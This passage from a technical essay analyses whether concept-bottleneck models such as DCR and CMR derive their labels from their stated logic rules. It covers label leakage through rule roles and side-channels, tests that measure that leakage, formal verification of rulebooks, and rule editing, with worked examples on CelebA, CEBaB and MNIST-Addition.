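These results apply to perfect models. Marconato and colleagues also review a bound on how many concepts a model can get wrong when it makes few label errors and processes each input separately. With two images, the bound is proportional to the square root of the label error, so halving the bound requires cutting the label error to a quarter. This again assumes that the model receives the rule and that pairing a digit with itself gives a different label for each digit.

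DCR doesn't meet these conditions because it learns its rules. If the encoder gives the digits different numbers, DCR can adjust its rules to match and still predict the same labels. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to number ten digits, and the sums don't determine which one a person would choose. Marconato and colleagues describe four types of models as the most studied in this field. All four use known rules, and neither DCR nor CMR is among them.

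The most direct way to keep the concepts' meaning is to train on annotated concepts. CMR was trained this way in all the experiments by Debot and colleagues, and DCR in most of the experiments in its own paper. People then choose what each concept means, but the encoder can still get individual concepts wrong. CMR's concept accuracy on CelebA is about 87%. If mistakes were independent and equally common for all concepts, a rule with five literals would have all five concept values right only about half the time.

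## Does the executed rule explain the label?

When DCR labels a fruit "banana" with the rule "yellow and not round", it computes the score by running that rule on the truth values. The photograph can affect the label only through the rule and the truth values. In this sense the rule is faithful, unlike an explanation that a separate method constructs afterwards for a black-box model. CMR's rules are faithful in the same way, although CMR adds up the results of several rules when the selector does not pick a single one.

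However, readers usually take a rule such as "yellow and not round" to be the reason why the fruit counts as a banana. Whether it is the reason depends on why the network produced this rule rather than one that gives the opposite label, which the rule doesn't show. A network could recognise the banana from the pixels and then produce any rule that happens to be true of it, in which case the rule would compute the label without explaining it.

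Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of interpretability. A model is functionally interpretable if a person can understand the function that turns the concepts and any side-channel into the label. It is representation-interpretable if it derives the label only from information that people understand, which in these models means the concepts. In their most extreme example, a single neuron in the side-channel contains the label and a linear layer copies it. A person can understand that layer, but the prediction doesn't depend on the concepts. They class DCR and CMR as functionally interpretable, but as representation-interpretable only to the extent that the label doesn't depend on the choice of rule.

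Barbiero and colleagues make a stronger claim, that DCR gives the user "full knowledge and control over the concept-to-task decision-making process". This is true of how DCR runs the rule, but not of how it writes the rule.

### How DCR can put the label into a rule

In DCR, a literal is true when the concept's role φ and truth value c agree: ℓ = (φ ⇔ c). The network can therefore make a rule true for any concept values by setting each concept's role to match its truth value, or make it false by reversing the role of one relevant concept.

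Take a fruit that is soft, not round and yellow, and suppose all three concepts are relevant.

| | Soft | Round | Yellow | Score for "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth value | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Roles for "soft and not round and yellow" | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Literals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Roles for "soft and not round and not yellow" | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Literals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose that a concept's embedding contains both the concept's truth value and the label y. The role network can then compute φ = (y ⇔ c), and the literal becomes

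ℓ = ((y ⇔ c) ⇔ c) = y.

The truth value cancels out, so the literal would equal the label even if the concept had nothing to do with fruit. One such embedding is enough if the other roles match their truth values. Barbiero and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but it follows from their equation. It also works with soft values, unless a truth value is exactly 0.5. For a truth value of 0.7, a role of 1 gives a literal of 0.7 and a role of 0 gives 0.3, so the network can still put the literal on either side of the 0.5 threshold.

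The equation shows only what DCR could do. Whether a trained DCR does it depends partly on whether the embeddings contain enough information, and they seem to. Parisini and colleagues examined Concept Embedding Models, which supplied the embeddings in most of DCR's experiments. These models contain information about the label by design, and the study also found leakage between concepts, meaning that the representation of one concept contains information about others.

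DCR's results suggest that it uses information about the label that the embeddings contain but the truth values lack. Its advantage over readable models was largest on Dot and CelebA, where the embeddings contain such information, which can affect the label only through the rule. In the CelebA experiment, where some of the concepts changed between training and testing, the readable models did little better than chance, while DCR still predicted well. Barbiero and colleagues attribute this to DCR writing its rules from the embeddings alone. But if the rules still work when their literals refer to different attributes, the roles they give the concepts probably contain much of the information about the label.

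A reader can't tell from the rules whether DCR derived the label from the concepts or worked backwards from the label. On XOR and Trigonometry, a true rule lists the input's own concept values in either case.

### Three rules that let the selector decide

CMR's stored rules are the same for every input, so its selector can't change a role to suit the label. But Debot and colleagues prove that CMR can match any neural network on a yes/no label anyway. Their proof needs only three rules:

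- The always-true rule marks every concept as irrelevant.
- The "all concepts hold" rule marks every concept as positive.
- The "no concept holds" rule marks every concept as negative.

The selector can produce either label for any concept values. It can predict 1 by picking the always-true rule. It can predict 0 by picking a rule that is false for the current input, such as "all concepts hold" when at least one concept is absent, or "no concept holds" when every concept is present.

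The proof needs two rules for predicting 0 because CMR can't store a rule that is false for every combination of concept values. Each concept has only one role in a rule, so a rule can't require both "yellow" and "not yellow".

The proof makes no assumptions about the concepts, so CMR could be as accurate as a neural network without a bottleneck even if the concepts were random noise. Debot and colleagues present this as an advantage, because an incomplete concept set no longer limits accuracy. But they acknowledge that with these three rules "the selector simply becomes a proxy for y", and that CMR is only as interpretable as the rules it learns.

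### Always-true and never-true rules in trained models

The rulebooks that Debot and colleagues print from their first training run contain rules much like those in the proof. On CEBaB, CMR learned these rules for negative and positive reviews:

| Rule | Label | Food | Ambience | Service | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | negative | any | any | any | any |
| 2 | negative | bad | not bad | not good | unknown |
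| 3 | negative | not bad | not bad | not good | unknown |
| 4 | negative | bad | not good | not good | unknown |
| 5–7 | negative | good, bad and unknown at once | further conditions | further conditions | further conditions |
| 8 | positive | any | any | any | any |
| 9 | positive | not bad | not bad | any | unknown |
| 10 | positive | bad | any | not good | unknown |
| 11 | positive | bad | not bad | any | unknown |
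| 12 | positive | good, bad and unknown at once | further conditions | further conditions | further conditions |

Rules 1 and 8 have no conditions, so they are always true. Rules 5 to 7 and rule 12 can't be true for any consistent description of a review, because food can't be good, bad and unknown at once. CMR avoids the limit of one role per concept by treating these three values as separate concepts. The encoder predicts each value separately, so in principle it could wrongly predict all three. Each label thus has both an always-true rule and a never-true one, and the selector can produce either label for any review.

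The other rules don't determine the label either. If a review complains about the food and service but doesn't mention the ambience or noise, rules 2 and 4 for "negative" are true, but so are rules 10 and 11 for "positive". If the selector picked rule 10, the explanation would be that the review is positive because the food is bad and the service is not good.

The CelebA experiment with a single concept matches the proof exactly. The concept is "5 o'clock shadow", and the labels are "black hair", "male" and "wavy hair". For each label, CMR learned an always-true rule, a rule that requires the shadow and a rule that requires its absence. Debot and colleagues agree that these rules aren't meaningful, but say they naturally result from having only one concept. With one yes/no concept, a fixed label predictor could output at most two of the eight combinations of the three labels. CMR was about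 as accurate with this one concept as with many, so the selector must have supplied most of the information.

With 12 concepts, the pattern is less obvious but still present. One rule for each label requires all 12 concepts, including both "bald" and "blond hair", so it is never true in practice. No rule for "male" is always true, but one of the two remaining rules is "not bald and not blond", which is true of every dark-haired woman in the dataset, so the selector has to pick a different rule for them.

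The rules also look odd with 37 concepts. The shortest rule for "male" that Debot and colleagues print has ten literals, including "not bald", "no mustache" and "no receding hairline". Another rule requires a goatee, a mustache, heavy makeup and lipstick.

A milder case occurs in the version of MNIST-Addition that lacks concepts for 0 and 1. For the sum 4, CMR learned a rule that requires a 3 on one image and negates all the other available digits. This rule is correct when the other digit is a 1, but it also holds when the other digit is a 0 and the sum is 3. The concepts narrow the answer to these two sums, and the selector uses the images to choose between them. The rule therefore explains only part of the prediction, because it doesn't show whether the other digit is a 0 or a 1.

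Two further experiments on CEBaB suggest that the selector contributes a lot to CMR's accuracy. When Debot and colleagues gave CMR only the rules from a decision tree, it was more accurate than the tree, which they attribute to the selector. They also found that CMR was about equally accurate however many rules they allowed. If accuracy depended mainly on the rules, a very small rulebook should have reduced it.

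### Does the prototype term prevent this?

Debot and colleagues respond to the proof with the prototype term, which favours a specific rule over the always-true one. With 12 concepts, the always-true rule scores 0.5¹², or about 0.0002.

But if no specific rule fits a positive example, only the always-true rule gives the right label. Every false rule contributes 0 to the probability of that label, so even a contribution of 0.0002 is an improvement. CMR can therefore benefit from keeping an always-true rule for exceptions, which is how Debot and colleagues interpret the one it learned on CEBaB. CMR learned that rule with the prototype term in place and up to 15 rules allowed per label.

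The term has no effect on negative examples, so a rule that is never true gets all of them right without penalty. When CMR predicts that a review is not positive because the food isn't simultaneously good, bad and unknown, the reader learns nothing about the review.

Even where the term works as intended, it favours literals that describe the positive examples, whether or not those literals distinguish them from the negative ones. This may be why "no mustache" appears in a rule for "male". Most of the men for whom the selector picks this rule presumably have no mustache, but the same is true of nearly all women.

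### What does reading the rulebook reveal?

The other reply is that people can inspect the rulebook. This is an advantage over DCR, which has no complete list of rules to check. Someone who reads the CEBaB rules can see that the selector can choose either label.

Suppose each concept value is fixed at 0 or 1. The selector can then change the prediction for a label if and only if some of that label's stored rules are true and others are false. A reader can check this for any combination of concept values without understanding the selector.

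On MNIST-Addition, CMR learned one correct rule for each pair of digits. For two fours, all ten rules for the sum 9 are false, so the model can't predict 9. For a four and a five, one rule is true and nine are false, so the model predicts 9 only if the selector picks the true one. So the selector can make the model miss a 9, but it can't make the model predict 9 for digits with a different sum. The concepts therefore fully justify a positive prediction, even though nobody can see how the selector works. On CEBaB, each label has a single rule that is always true, so this guarantee doesn't hold.

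The rulebook doesn't show how often the selector uses each rule. The selector might use rule 10 on CEBaB for a few positive reviews that mention bad food, or only to predict 0 for reviews of restaurants with good food. If it almost never picked the always-true and never-true rules, they would matter little. Debot and colleagues don't report counts for these rules, although summing the selector's probabilities over a test set would be easy.

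### Giving the selector only the concepts

Another option is to give the selector only the concept predictions, as Debot and colleagues did on MNIST-Addition and suggest for complete concept sets. This limits what can influence the choice of rule, but how much depends on whether the selector receives rounded predictions, which they don't specify.

| The selector receives | Can information outside the concepts affect the label? | Can the selector still decide the label by itself? |
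|---|---|---|
| A vector from the image or text | yes | yes |
| Unrounded concept predictions | yes, through leakage in the decimals | yes |
| Concept predictions rounded to 0 or 1 | no | yes |

If the selector and the rules both receive rounded concept predictions, two inputs with the same concept values always get the same label. The choice of rule then can't depend on information missing from the concepts, such as a mustache or a missing digit. But the selector is a neural network, so it can compute any function of the concepts and express the result by choosing between an always-true and a never-true rule. Suppose a diagnosis requires at least five of ten symptoms. The selector can count the symptoms and pick the always-true rule when there are at least five. The label then depends only on the symptoms, but the reader sees a rule with no conditions, which doesn't show that the label depends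 on a count.

The choice of rule can hide either extra information or a computation on the concepts. Restricting the selector removes the extra information, but then an incomplete concept set limits accuracy again. The computation can be visible only if the rules are informative, as CMR's are for MNIST-Addition.

The same restriction would affect DCR more, because it can't solve XOR with embeddings that contain only truth values. Debot and Marra show that a side-channel can also make up for the limits of a linear label predictor. Such a predictor can compute XOR if the side-channel supplies "c₁ and not c₂" and "c₂ and not c₁".

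### DCR's stability and counterfactual scores

Barbiero and colleagues tested DCR's explanations in two other ways, comparing them with decision trees, a ReLU network explained by logic rules, and LIME explanations of XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. LIME explains a black-box prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one input.

The stability test measures how much an explanation changes when random noise slightly alters the input but not the prediction. The scores cover a range of noise levels, and lower is better.

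| Explanation | XOR | Trigonometry | Dot | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCR | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.165 | 0.000 |
| LIME on XGBoost | 0.984 | 0.013 | 0.592 | 1.900 |
| ReLU network | 0.939 | 0.110 | 0.148 | 0.995 |
| Decision tree | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

DCR is clearly more stable than LIME, and it matches the tree except on Dot. Stability is useful because people would distrust an explanation that changed for no apparent reason, but it doesn't show that the rule is the reason for the label. If DCR worked backwards from the label, with φ = (y ⇔ c), its roles would also stay the same as long as the label and the concept values did.

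The counterfactual test flips concepts in order of relevance and records how confident the model is in its original prediction. A low score means confidence drops after few flips, so the explanation includes concepts that affect the prediction.

| Explanation | XOR | Trigonometry | Dot | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCR | 0.344 | 0.255 | 0.394 | 0.705 |
| Decision tree | 0.339 | 0.395 | 0.443 | 0.185 |
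| LIME on XGBoost | 0.674 | 0.424 | 0.450 | 0.249 |
| ReLU network | 0.622 | 0.469 | 0.448 | 0.279 |
| Logistic regression | 0.992 | 0.451 | 0.530 | 0.347 |
| XGBoost | 0.680 | 0.739 | 0.804 | 0.924 |

Barbiero and colleagues state that DCR has the lowest score on three of the four datasets, but in their table it is lowest only on Trigonometry and Dot. The tree scores 0.005 lower on XOR, which is effectively a tie because both methods have margins of error of about 0.5. The margins are nearly as wide on Trigonometry and Dot, so DCR's lead there is uncertain too.

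On Mutagenicity, DCR did much worse than every method except XGBoost without an explainer. Barbiero and colleagues attribute this to rules that give many concepts equal relevance. Equal relevance can't fully explain the result, because a conjunction becomes false as soon as one fully relevant literal is false. Either many of the relevances were well below 1, or DCR wrote a new rule after each flip, in which case the network may have adapted the rules in ways that preserved the original label.

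A low counterfactual score confirms that the rule computes the label, but it doesn't rule out that DCR wrote the rule to fit a label it had already determined. With φ = (y ⇔ c) and all concepts relevant, every literal is true when the label is 1. If the rule stays fixed, flipping any one concept makes the rule's output drop to 0. A model could therefore do very well on this test while ignoring what its concepts mean.

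### Measuring how much the choice of rule matters

A more direct test is to count how often the model predicts different labels for inputs with the same concept values. One would round the concept predictions on a test set, group the inputs whose rounded values match, and measure the share of inputs whose predicted label differs from the most common one in their group. Even the best fixed function of the rounded concepts would fail to reproduce that share of the predictions.

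In the three-number example with one concept missing, a perfect model would have a share of 25%, because a fixed function can get at most 75% right. The share is always 0 for a bottleneck model with hard concepts. Barbiero and colleagues don't report this share for DCR, and Debot and colleagues don't report it for CMR.

The count works best with few concepts. With the 112 concepts of the bird dataset, it may be rare for two photographs to have exactly the same predicted values. In that case, one could train a flexible classifier to predict the model's own labels from the rounded concepts. If the classifier had enough data to learn everything the concepts determine about the label, its errors on new inputs would estimate how much the label depends on something else.

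Debot and Marra ran a related test on DCR and CMR. They compared a model's normal predictions with those it makes when the side-channel no longer depends on the input. For CMR, this means replacing the selector's probabilities for each input with fixed ones, such as their average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the predicted label stays the same.

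Suppose the average selector probability is 0.7 for "red and not square" and 0.3 for "red and on a table". Two photographs show something red that is neither square nor on a table. For the first, the selector picks "red and not square", so the label "apple" is 1. For the second, it picks the other rule, so the label is 0. With the probabilities fixed at their averages, both photographs get a value of 0.7 and the label 1. The label stays the same for one of the two photographs, so the score is 50%.

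The score is an estimate that becomes more precise with more test inputs. For a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs, Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. But the bound they use, 2·exp(−2nε²), gives a margin of about 4.3 percentage points, so the interval should be roughly 56% to 64%.

Debot and Marra tested the models on CelebA and MNIST-Addition. Models trained only for accuracy scored low on independence from the side-channel, meaning their labels often changed without it. On MNIST-Addition, models with readable label predictors, including DCR and CMR, could be either accurate or independent of the side-channel, but not both. CMR's rules should in theory have been expressive enough for both. Debot and Marra report that CMR came close to perfect on both measures after they changed how it learns its rules.

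A selector can get a low score even if it uses only information from the concepts. Suppose CMR's selector sees only the digits and chooses among ten correct rules for the sum 9. Exactly one rule is true for each pair of digits that adds up to 9. With fixed probabilities, the model predicts 9 for a pair only if that pair's rule has a probability above 0.5, which is possible for at most one of the ten rules. The prediction therefore changes for at least nine of the ten pairs, although the digits fully determined the original label. The score reflects both hidden information and hidden computation, while the count of identical concept values reflects only hidden information. Using both measures would show which of the two a model relies on.

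Debot and Marra also penalize the difference between the two kinds of prediction during training. The penalty made models rely less on the side-channel and respond more strongly to corrected concepts, and users can set its weight to choose how much accuracy to give up. For a linear model that predicts whether a person in CelebA is young, accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, while the largest weights moved from unnamed side-channel values to concepts such as grey hair. Debot and Marra leave the effect on the quality of learned rules to future work.

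Kalampalikis and colleagues instead measure how much of a model's predictive power comes from its concepts. Their Concept Channel Importance uses Shapley values, which average what each channel contributes when added first and when added second. Suppose the concepts alone reduce the prediction error by 0.4, the side-channel alone by 0.6, and both together by 0.7. The concepts contribute 0.4 when added first and 0.1 when added second, or 0.25 on average. The side-channel contributes 0.6 when added first and 0.3 when added second, or 0.45 on average. The concepts' importance is 0.25 / 0.70, or about 36%, which is below the 50% they require. They didn't test DCR or CMR, but one could apply the measure to CMR by treating its concept predictions and selector probabilities as the two channels.

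None of these tests check whether the concept values are right. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses "faithful" for the concept predictor alone and shows that leakage and unfaithful concept prediction can occur separately. In one experiment, a label predictor exploited leaked information even though the concept predictor had learned from the right data. In another, a leakage measure detected no leakage, but the concept predictor, trained on data that differed from the task's, was unfaithful. A CMR whose labels depended only on its concepts could therefore still apply a sensible rule to wrong concept values.

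## What can be proved about the rules before deployment?

The buyer of a fruit classifier may want to be certain that it never labels something an apple after predicting the concept "blue". Tests on photographs can't guarantee this, because an untested photograph might be an exception. Verification means proving that a property holds for every combination of concept values and every rule the model could select. This is possible for CMR, because its rulebook is finite and doesn't change after training, but not for DCR.

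### Why nobody can verify DCR in advance

Proving something about DCR requires knowing which rules it can write. Debot and colleagues point out that DCR writes a new rule for each input, so nobody can inspect them all beforehand. Barbiero and colleagues build a formula for each class, but it only joins the rules that DCR wrote for the training inputs and doesn't cover the rules it may write for new ones.

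Nothing useful can be proved under the conservative assumption that DCR might write any conjunction, because DCR could then give a blue fruit either label. The alternative is to analyse the role and relevance networks themselves, which would mean proving statements about concept embeddings, whose individual numbers people can't interpret.

Testing for inference equivariance, as Barbiero and colleagues propose in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, doesn't help either. Even if DCR passed that test for every rule it has written so far, we still wouldn't know what rule it would write for a new input.

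A user can still check DCR's rules one at a time while the model is running. For example, a program could reject any rule for "apple" that doesn't contain "not blue". But nobody would know before deployment how often it would reject a rule.

### Turning a rulebook into one formula

Debot and colleagues convert CMR's rulebook for a label into a formula of propositional logic, in which every variable is either true or false. This takes three steps:

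1. Fill in the roles. Each stored rule then becomes an ordinary conjunction of literals.
2. Replace "the selector picks rule j" with a new variable, sⱼ. The formula no longer contains the neural network that makes the choice.
3. Add the condition that exactly one of these new variables is true.

Their example has two concepts and two rules. In rule 1, c₁ is positive and c₂ is irrelevant, so the rule is "c₁". In rule 2, c₁ is positive and c₂ is negative, so the rule is "c₁ and not c₂". The formula is

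(s₁ ⊕ s₂) ∧ ( y ⇔ (s₁ ∧ c₁) ∨ (s₂ ∧ c₁ ∧ ¬c₂) ),

where ⊕ means exclusive or. With three rules, a chain of exclusive ors would not be enough, because it is also true when all three variables are true. One would instead require that at least one variable is true and that no two are true together.

A property follows from the formula if it is true in every case the formula allows. Here, four combinations of concept values and two possible selections give eight cases.

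| c₁ | c₂ | Label if the selector picks "c₁" | Label if the selector picks "c₁ and not c₂" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

- "y implies c₁" follows, because the label is 1 only in rows where c₁ is 1.
- "y implies not c₂" does not follow. If both concepts hold and the selector picks "c₁", the label is 1 although c₂ holds.
- "c₁ implies y" does not follow either. If both concepts hold and the selector picks "c₁ and not c₂", the label is 0 although c₁ holds.

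Both counterexamples come from the last row, which is the only one where the selector's choice matters.

### Prohibitions are easier to prove than obligations

A prohibition has the form "y implies φ", where y is a label and φ is a statement about the concepts. It follows from the stored rules exactly when every rule for y implies φ. To prove "apple implies not blue", it is enough to check that "blue" has a negative role in every rule for "apple".

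An obligation has the form "φ implies y", and it follows only if every stored rule for y is true whenever φ holds. For example, suppose the obligation is "pedestrian present implies brake". If a rule for "brake" contains any other literal, such as "not green light", it can be false when a pedestrian is present, and the selector might pick it. The obligation therefore follows only if every rule for "brake" is either "pedestrian present" or the always-true rule, and a rulebook that limited would hardly be worth learning.

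Engineers could avoid this problem by making the dangerous action the label. "Keep driving implies no pedestrian" is a prohibition, so it requires only that every rule for "keep driving" include "no pedestrian".

Debot and colleagues ran their own checks with a simple program that tries every combination of concept values. With 12 concepts and three rules, there are 4,096 × 3 = 12,288 cases. The bird dataset has 112 concepts, which give about 5 × 10³³ combinations even before counting the rules. They suggest using standard formal verification tools when there are too many cases to try.

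### At most one digit per image

On MNIST-Addition, Debot and colleagues verified that CMR never uses more than one positive digit per image to predict a sum. In logic, if the label for a sum is 1 and an image shows one digit, then it doesn't show any other:

y ∧ (image shows j) ⇒ ¬(image shows i), for all i ≠ j.

This follows because each learned rule requires one digit per image and negates the other nine.

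However, the encoder already guarantees the same thing for this dataset. It gives the ten digits of an image probabilities that add up to 1, so at most one of them can exceed one half. After rounding, no image can be assigned two digits, whatever the rules are. The check therefore demonstrates the method but hardly makes the model safer. It would be more useful to prove that a predicted sum always matches the predicted digits, which also follows from the learned rules.

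The original check would fail for the variant without concepts for 0 and 1. One rule that CMR learned there for the sum 0 requires a 6, a 7, an 8 and a 9. There are only two images, so at least one would have to show two digits. The rule is therefore never true in practice, but the formula doesn't exclude this case. To prove the property, one has to add the assumption that no image shows two digits, which is safe here because the encoder enforces it.

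### Bald people without wavy hair

The other published check is for CelebA with 12 concepts. Debot and colleagues state that "bald implies not wavy hair" follows from the learned rulebook, which has three rules for "wavy hair":

| Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 7 | all 12 concepts hold, including "bald", "blond hair" and "brown hair" |
| 8 | no 5 o'clock shadow, no bags under the eyes, not bald, no big nose, no bushy eyebrows, not chubby |
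| 9 | no arched eyebrows, not bald, not blond, not blurry, not chubby |

Rules 8 and 9 contain "not bald", but rule 7 requires "bald". The formula alone therefore doesn't guarantee the property, because if all 12 concepts hold and the selector picks rule 7, the model predicts wavy hair for a bald person. Debot and colleagues disregard rule 7 because nobody can be both bald and blond. The property follows only with this extra assumption.

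Unlike the digit encoder, the CelebA encoder doesn't enforce the assumption. It computes a separate probability for each concept, so it could predict both "bald" and "blond hair". To make rule 7 true, it would have to predict all 12 concepts at once, which is very unlikely but possible. A program could enforce the assumption by setting "blond hair" to 0 whenever "bald" is 1, before the rules run.

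Under the same assumption, one can check other properties against the printed rulebook. Each label has three rules, but the assumption excludes the one that requires all 12 concepts.

| Property | The two other rules for the label | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| bald ⇒ not wavy hair | both contain "not bald" | yes |
| bald ⇒ not black hair | one doesn't mention "bald" | no |
| blond hair ⇒ not black hair | one doesn't mention "blond hair" | no |
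| bald ⇒ not male | both contain "not bald" | yes |
| blond hair ⇒ not male | both contain "not blond" | yes |

Debot and colleagues report only the property in the first row. The second and third rows are just as sensible, but nobody can prove them for this model. The last two are worse because they can be proved and are clearly undesirable. Once the encoder predicts that a man is bald or blond, CMR cannot label him male. If few men in the dataset are bald or blond, this might barely lower the average accuracy, but anyone who checks the rulebook can find it. Verification may be most useful for finding mistakes like these.

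With 37 concepts, proving "bald implies not wavy hair" requires more assumptions, because one of the printed rules for "wavy hair" needs brown hair and bangs but doesn't mention "bald". The proof would also have to assume, for example, that nobody is both bald and brown-haired.

### What an always-true rule does to a proof

If one of the stored rules for a label y is always true, a prohibition "y implies φ" cannot be proved unless φ holds for every combination of concept values. Otherwise, the selector could pick the always-true rule for a combination where φ is false, making the label 1 and violating the property. Similarly, if one of the rules is never true, an obligation "φ implies y" cannot be proved unless φ is impossible.

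CMR learned both kinds of rule for each label on CEBaB, so nobody can prove even that it won't classify a review with bad food, bad service and bad ambience as positive.

No single rulebook can be both verifiable and able to match any neural network, although Debot and colleagues present CMR as having both properties. To match any network, the selector must be able to produce either label for every combination of concept values, and then nothing about the label follows from the concepts. If a non-trivial property does follow, the model can produce only one label for some combinations, and it will be wrong about every input with those predicted concept values whose true label is the other one.

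### Does the proof hold for the weighted average?

The formula assumes that the selector picks a single rule and that each concept is either true or false. In fact, CMR averages the values of all its rules, weighted by the selector's probabilities, and a rule's value is the product of the probabilities of its literals. If the model predicts the label whenever this average is above one half, prohibitions still hold:

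1. The selector's probabilities add up to 1, and an average can't be larger than the largest value in it. So if the label probability is above one half, at least one rule has a value above one half.
2. That value is a product of numbers no larger than 1, so it can't be larger than any of them. Every literal in the rule therefore has a probability above one half.
3. Rounding the concepts then makes every literal true, so the rule is true. If every stored rule implies φ, then φ holds for the rounded concepts.

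In the earlier "apple" example, the label probability was above one half, the rule "red and not square" had a value of 0.72, and both of the rule's literals are true after rounding.

Obligations can fail if the concepts are not rounded. In the two-rule example, "c₁ and not c₂ implies y" follows from the formula, because both rules are true when c₁ holds and c₂ does not. But suppose c₁ has probability 0.7, c₂ has probability 0.3, and the selector assigns probability 1 to the rule "c₁ and not c₂". The label probability is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the model predicts 0. If the model rounds the concepts first, as CMR did in the experiments, both rules have the value 1, and so does the label probability.

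The threshold also matters because if a user instead picks the label with the highest score, that score may be below one half. Even a prohibition could then fail if the concepts are not rounded.

### The proof starts from the predicted concepts

The property "bald implies not wavy hair" doesn't cover bald people whom the encoder doesn't recognise as bald. But if it holds without exceptions, the share of bald people whom CMR labels as having wavy hair can't exceed the share whose baldness the encoder misses. Engineers can use test data to estimate the share the encoder misses.

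The encoder's overall accuracy isn't enough to show that a proved property will apply in practice. If two people in a hundred are bald, an encoder that never predicts baldness is 98% accurate for that concept, but a property proved for bald people never applies to anyone.

*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses the step from image to concept. Its model links each concept to a specific part of a medical image, so a user can see whether the encoder is basing its prediction on the right part. But this check depends on people inspecting images, so it can't guarantee that the encoder will be right about the next image.

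### The proof lets the selector choose any rule

Because the formula leaves out how the selector chooses a rule, a property can fail the check even if the trained model never violates it. In the addition experiment with only nine rules per sum, one rule for the sum 9 was true for two ones as well as for a one and an eight. The property "Sum is 9 implies that the digits add up to 9" therefore fails the check, although the selector might never pick this rule for two ones.

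A proof that ignores the selector depends only on the stored roles and any added assumptions. Engineers can therefore retrain the selector and the encoder without repeating the proof, as long as the rulebook stays the same and the assumptions still hold.

If the selector and the rules both receive only rounded concepts, engineers can also check the selector's actual choices. With 12 concepts, they would run the label predictor on all 4,096 combinations and record the labels. This works for any label predictor whose only input is a small number of rounded concepts, even an ordinary neural network. It doesn't work when the selector also receives a vector from the image, as it did on CelebA.

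### Verifying rules between concepts

In Hierarchical CMR, rules determine most of the concepts as well as the label. Debot and colleagues explain that the same encoding works for these rules. Each concept that has rules gets its own formula and selection variables, and all the formulas must hold at the same time. The source concepts, which the encoder predicts directly, can take any values.

For example, the rules of the driving model described earlier become these two formulas, with exactly one of s₁ and s₂ and exactly one of t₁ and t₂ being true:

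danger ⇔ (s₁ ∧ pedestrian) ∨ (s₂ ∧ pedestrian ∧ ¬green light)

brake ⇔ (t₁ ∧ danger) ∨ (t₂ ∧ ¬green light)

There are four combinations of the source concepts and four combinations of rules, which makes 16 cases. "Brake implies pedestrian or no green light" holds in all of them, because if the car brakes because of danger, there must be a pedestrian, and if it brakes for the other reason, the light isn't green. "Pedestrian implies brake" fails when the light is green and the model picks the danger rule that mentions the light, because it then predicts no danger and both rules for "brake" are false.

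The proof also holds for Hierarchical CMR's rounded averages. A concept can be 1 only if at least one of its rules is true, and 0 only if at least one is false. In either case, the formula allows the selector to pick that rule, so it covers every result the model can produce.

This makes it possible to prove relationships between concepts that would have to be assumed with CMR. On the bird dataset, the model stored five rules for each concept, and the two printed for "black throat" both contain "not yellow throat". If the other three do too, the model never predicts both colours for the same throat. But if a concept has the two rules "parent holds" and "parent does not hold", nothing about it can be proved from its parent.

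The number of cases to check grows quickly because each concept adds its own choice of rule. Ten concepts with five rules each allow almost 10 million combinations, so larger models would need a verification tool that doesn't try every case.

Debot and colleagues give one example of a property to verify in Hierarchical CMR: if a bird has black wings, the model predicts neither white wings nor "pigeon". They don't report running this check or any other on a trained model. They had also left for future work the testing of CMR against safety specifications in realistic, safety-critical settings, and nobody appears to have published such a test since.

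## Can people edit the rules and correct the concepts?

With the rulebook that CMR learned on CelebA, the model practically can't label a man male once the encoder predicts that he is bald. Because CMR stores its rules, someone who finds a fault like this can try to fix it by editing the rulebook (a rule intervention). As with other concept-based models, people can also correct the concepts for a single input at test time.

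### Adding a rule or excluding a role

Debot and colleagues describe two edits, both of which people make during training. The first is to add a rule by hand. The selector then learns to choose among the added and learned rules, and the learned rules may change in response.

The second edit is to stop a concept from taking a particular role in a learned rule. On CelebA, "bald" has a negative role in both of the rules for "male" that can be true in practice, so an engineer could exclude that role in both.

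Debot and colleagues write that excluding a role requires setting its logit to 0. A logit is the raw score that the decoder gives a role before a softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. But the softmax exponentiates each score, and exp(0) is 1, so a role with a logit of 0 can still have the highest probability. For example, if the logits for "bald" are −2, 2 and −1, changing the 2 to 0 still leaves that role as the most probable. To exclude the role, its probability has to be 0, which corresponds to a logit of minus infinity.

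| | Positive | Negative | Irrelevant | Role after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned probabilities | 0.017 | 0.936 | 0.047 | negative |
| Logit of "negative" set to 0 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | negative |
| Probability of "negative" set to 0 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.731 | irrelevant |

In their later paper on Hierarchical CMR, Debot and colleagues describe edits as changes to the probabilities of a concept's roles. To remove a concept from a rule, an engineer sets the probability of "irrelevant" to 1 and those of the other two roles to 0. The engineer has to keep these values fixed for the rest of training, or gradient descent could undo the edit.

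### Repairing merged rules in digit addition

Debot and colleagues tested the first edit on MNIST-Addition. They allowed CMR only nine rules per sum, which is too few for the sum 9, and gave the selector a vector computed from the images. After 300 passes through the training data, a program compared the learned rules with the true ones. The researchers then added all but one of the missing true rules and trained for another 100 passes.

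One learned rule for the sum 3 originally covered two pairs of digits. It marked 1 and 3 as irrelevant for the first image and 2 and 0 as irrelevant for the second, and it negated the other 16 concepts. The researchers then added the rule "first is 1 and second is 2". After further training, the learned rule became "first is 3 and second is 0".

| Digits | Correct sum | Merged rule for 3 | Added rule for 3 | Learned rule for 3 after further training |
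|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | true | true | false |
| 3 and 0 | 3 | true | false | true |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | true | false | false |
| 3 and 2 | 5 | true | false | false |

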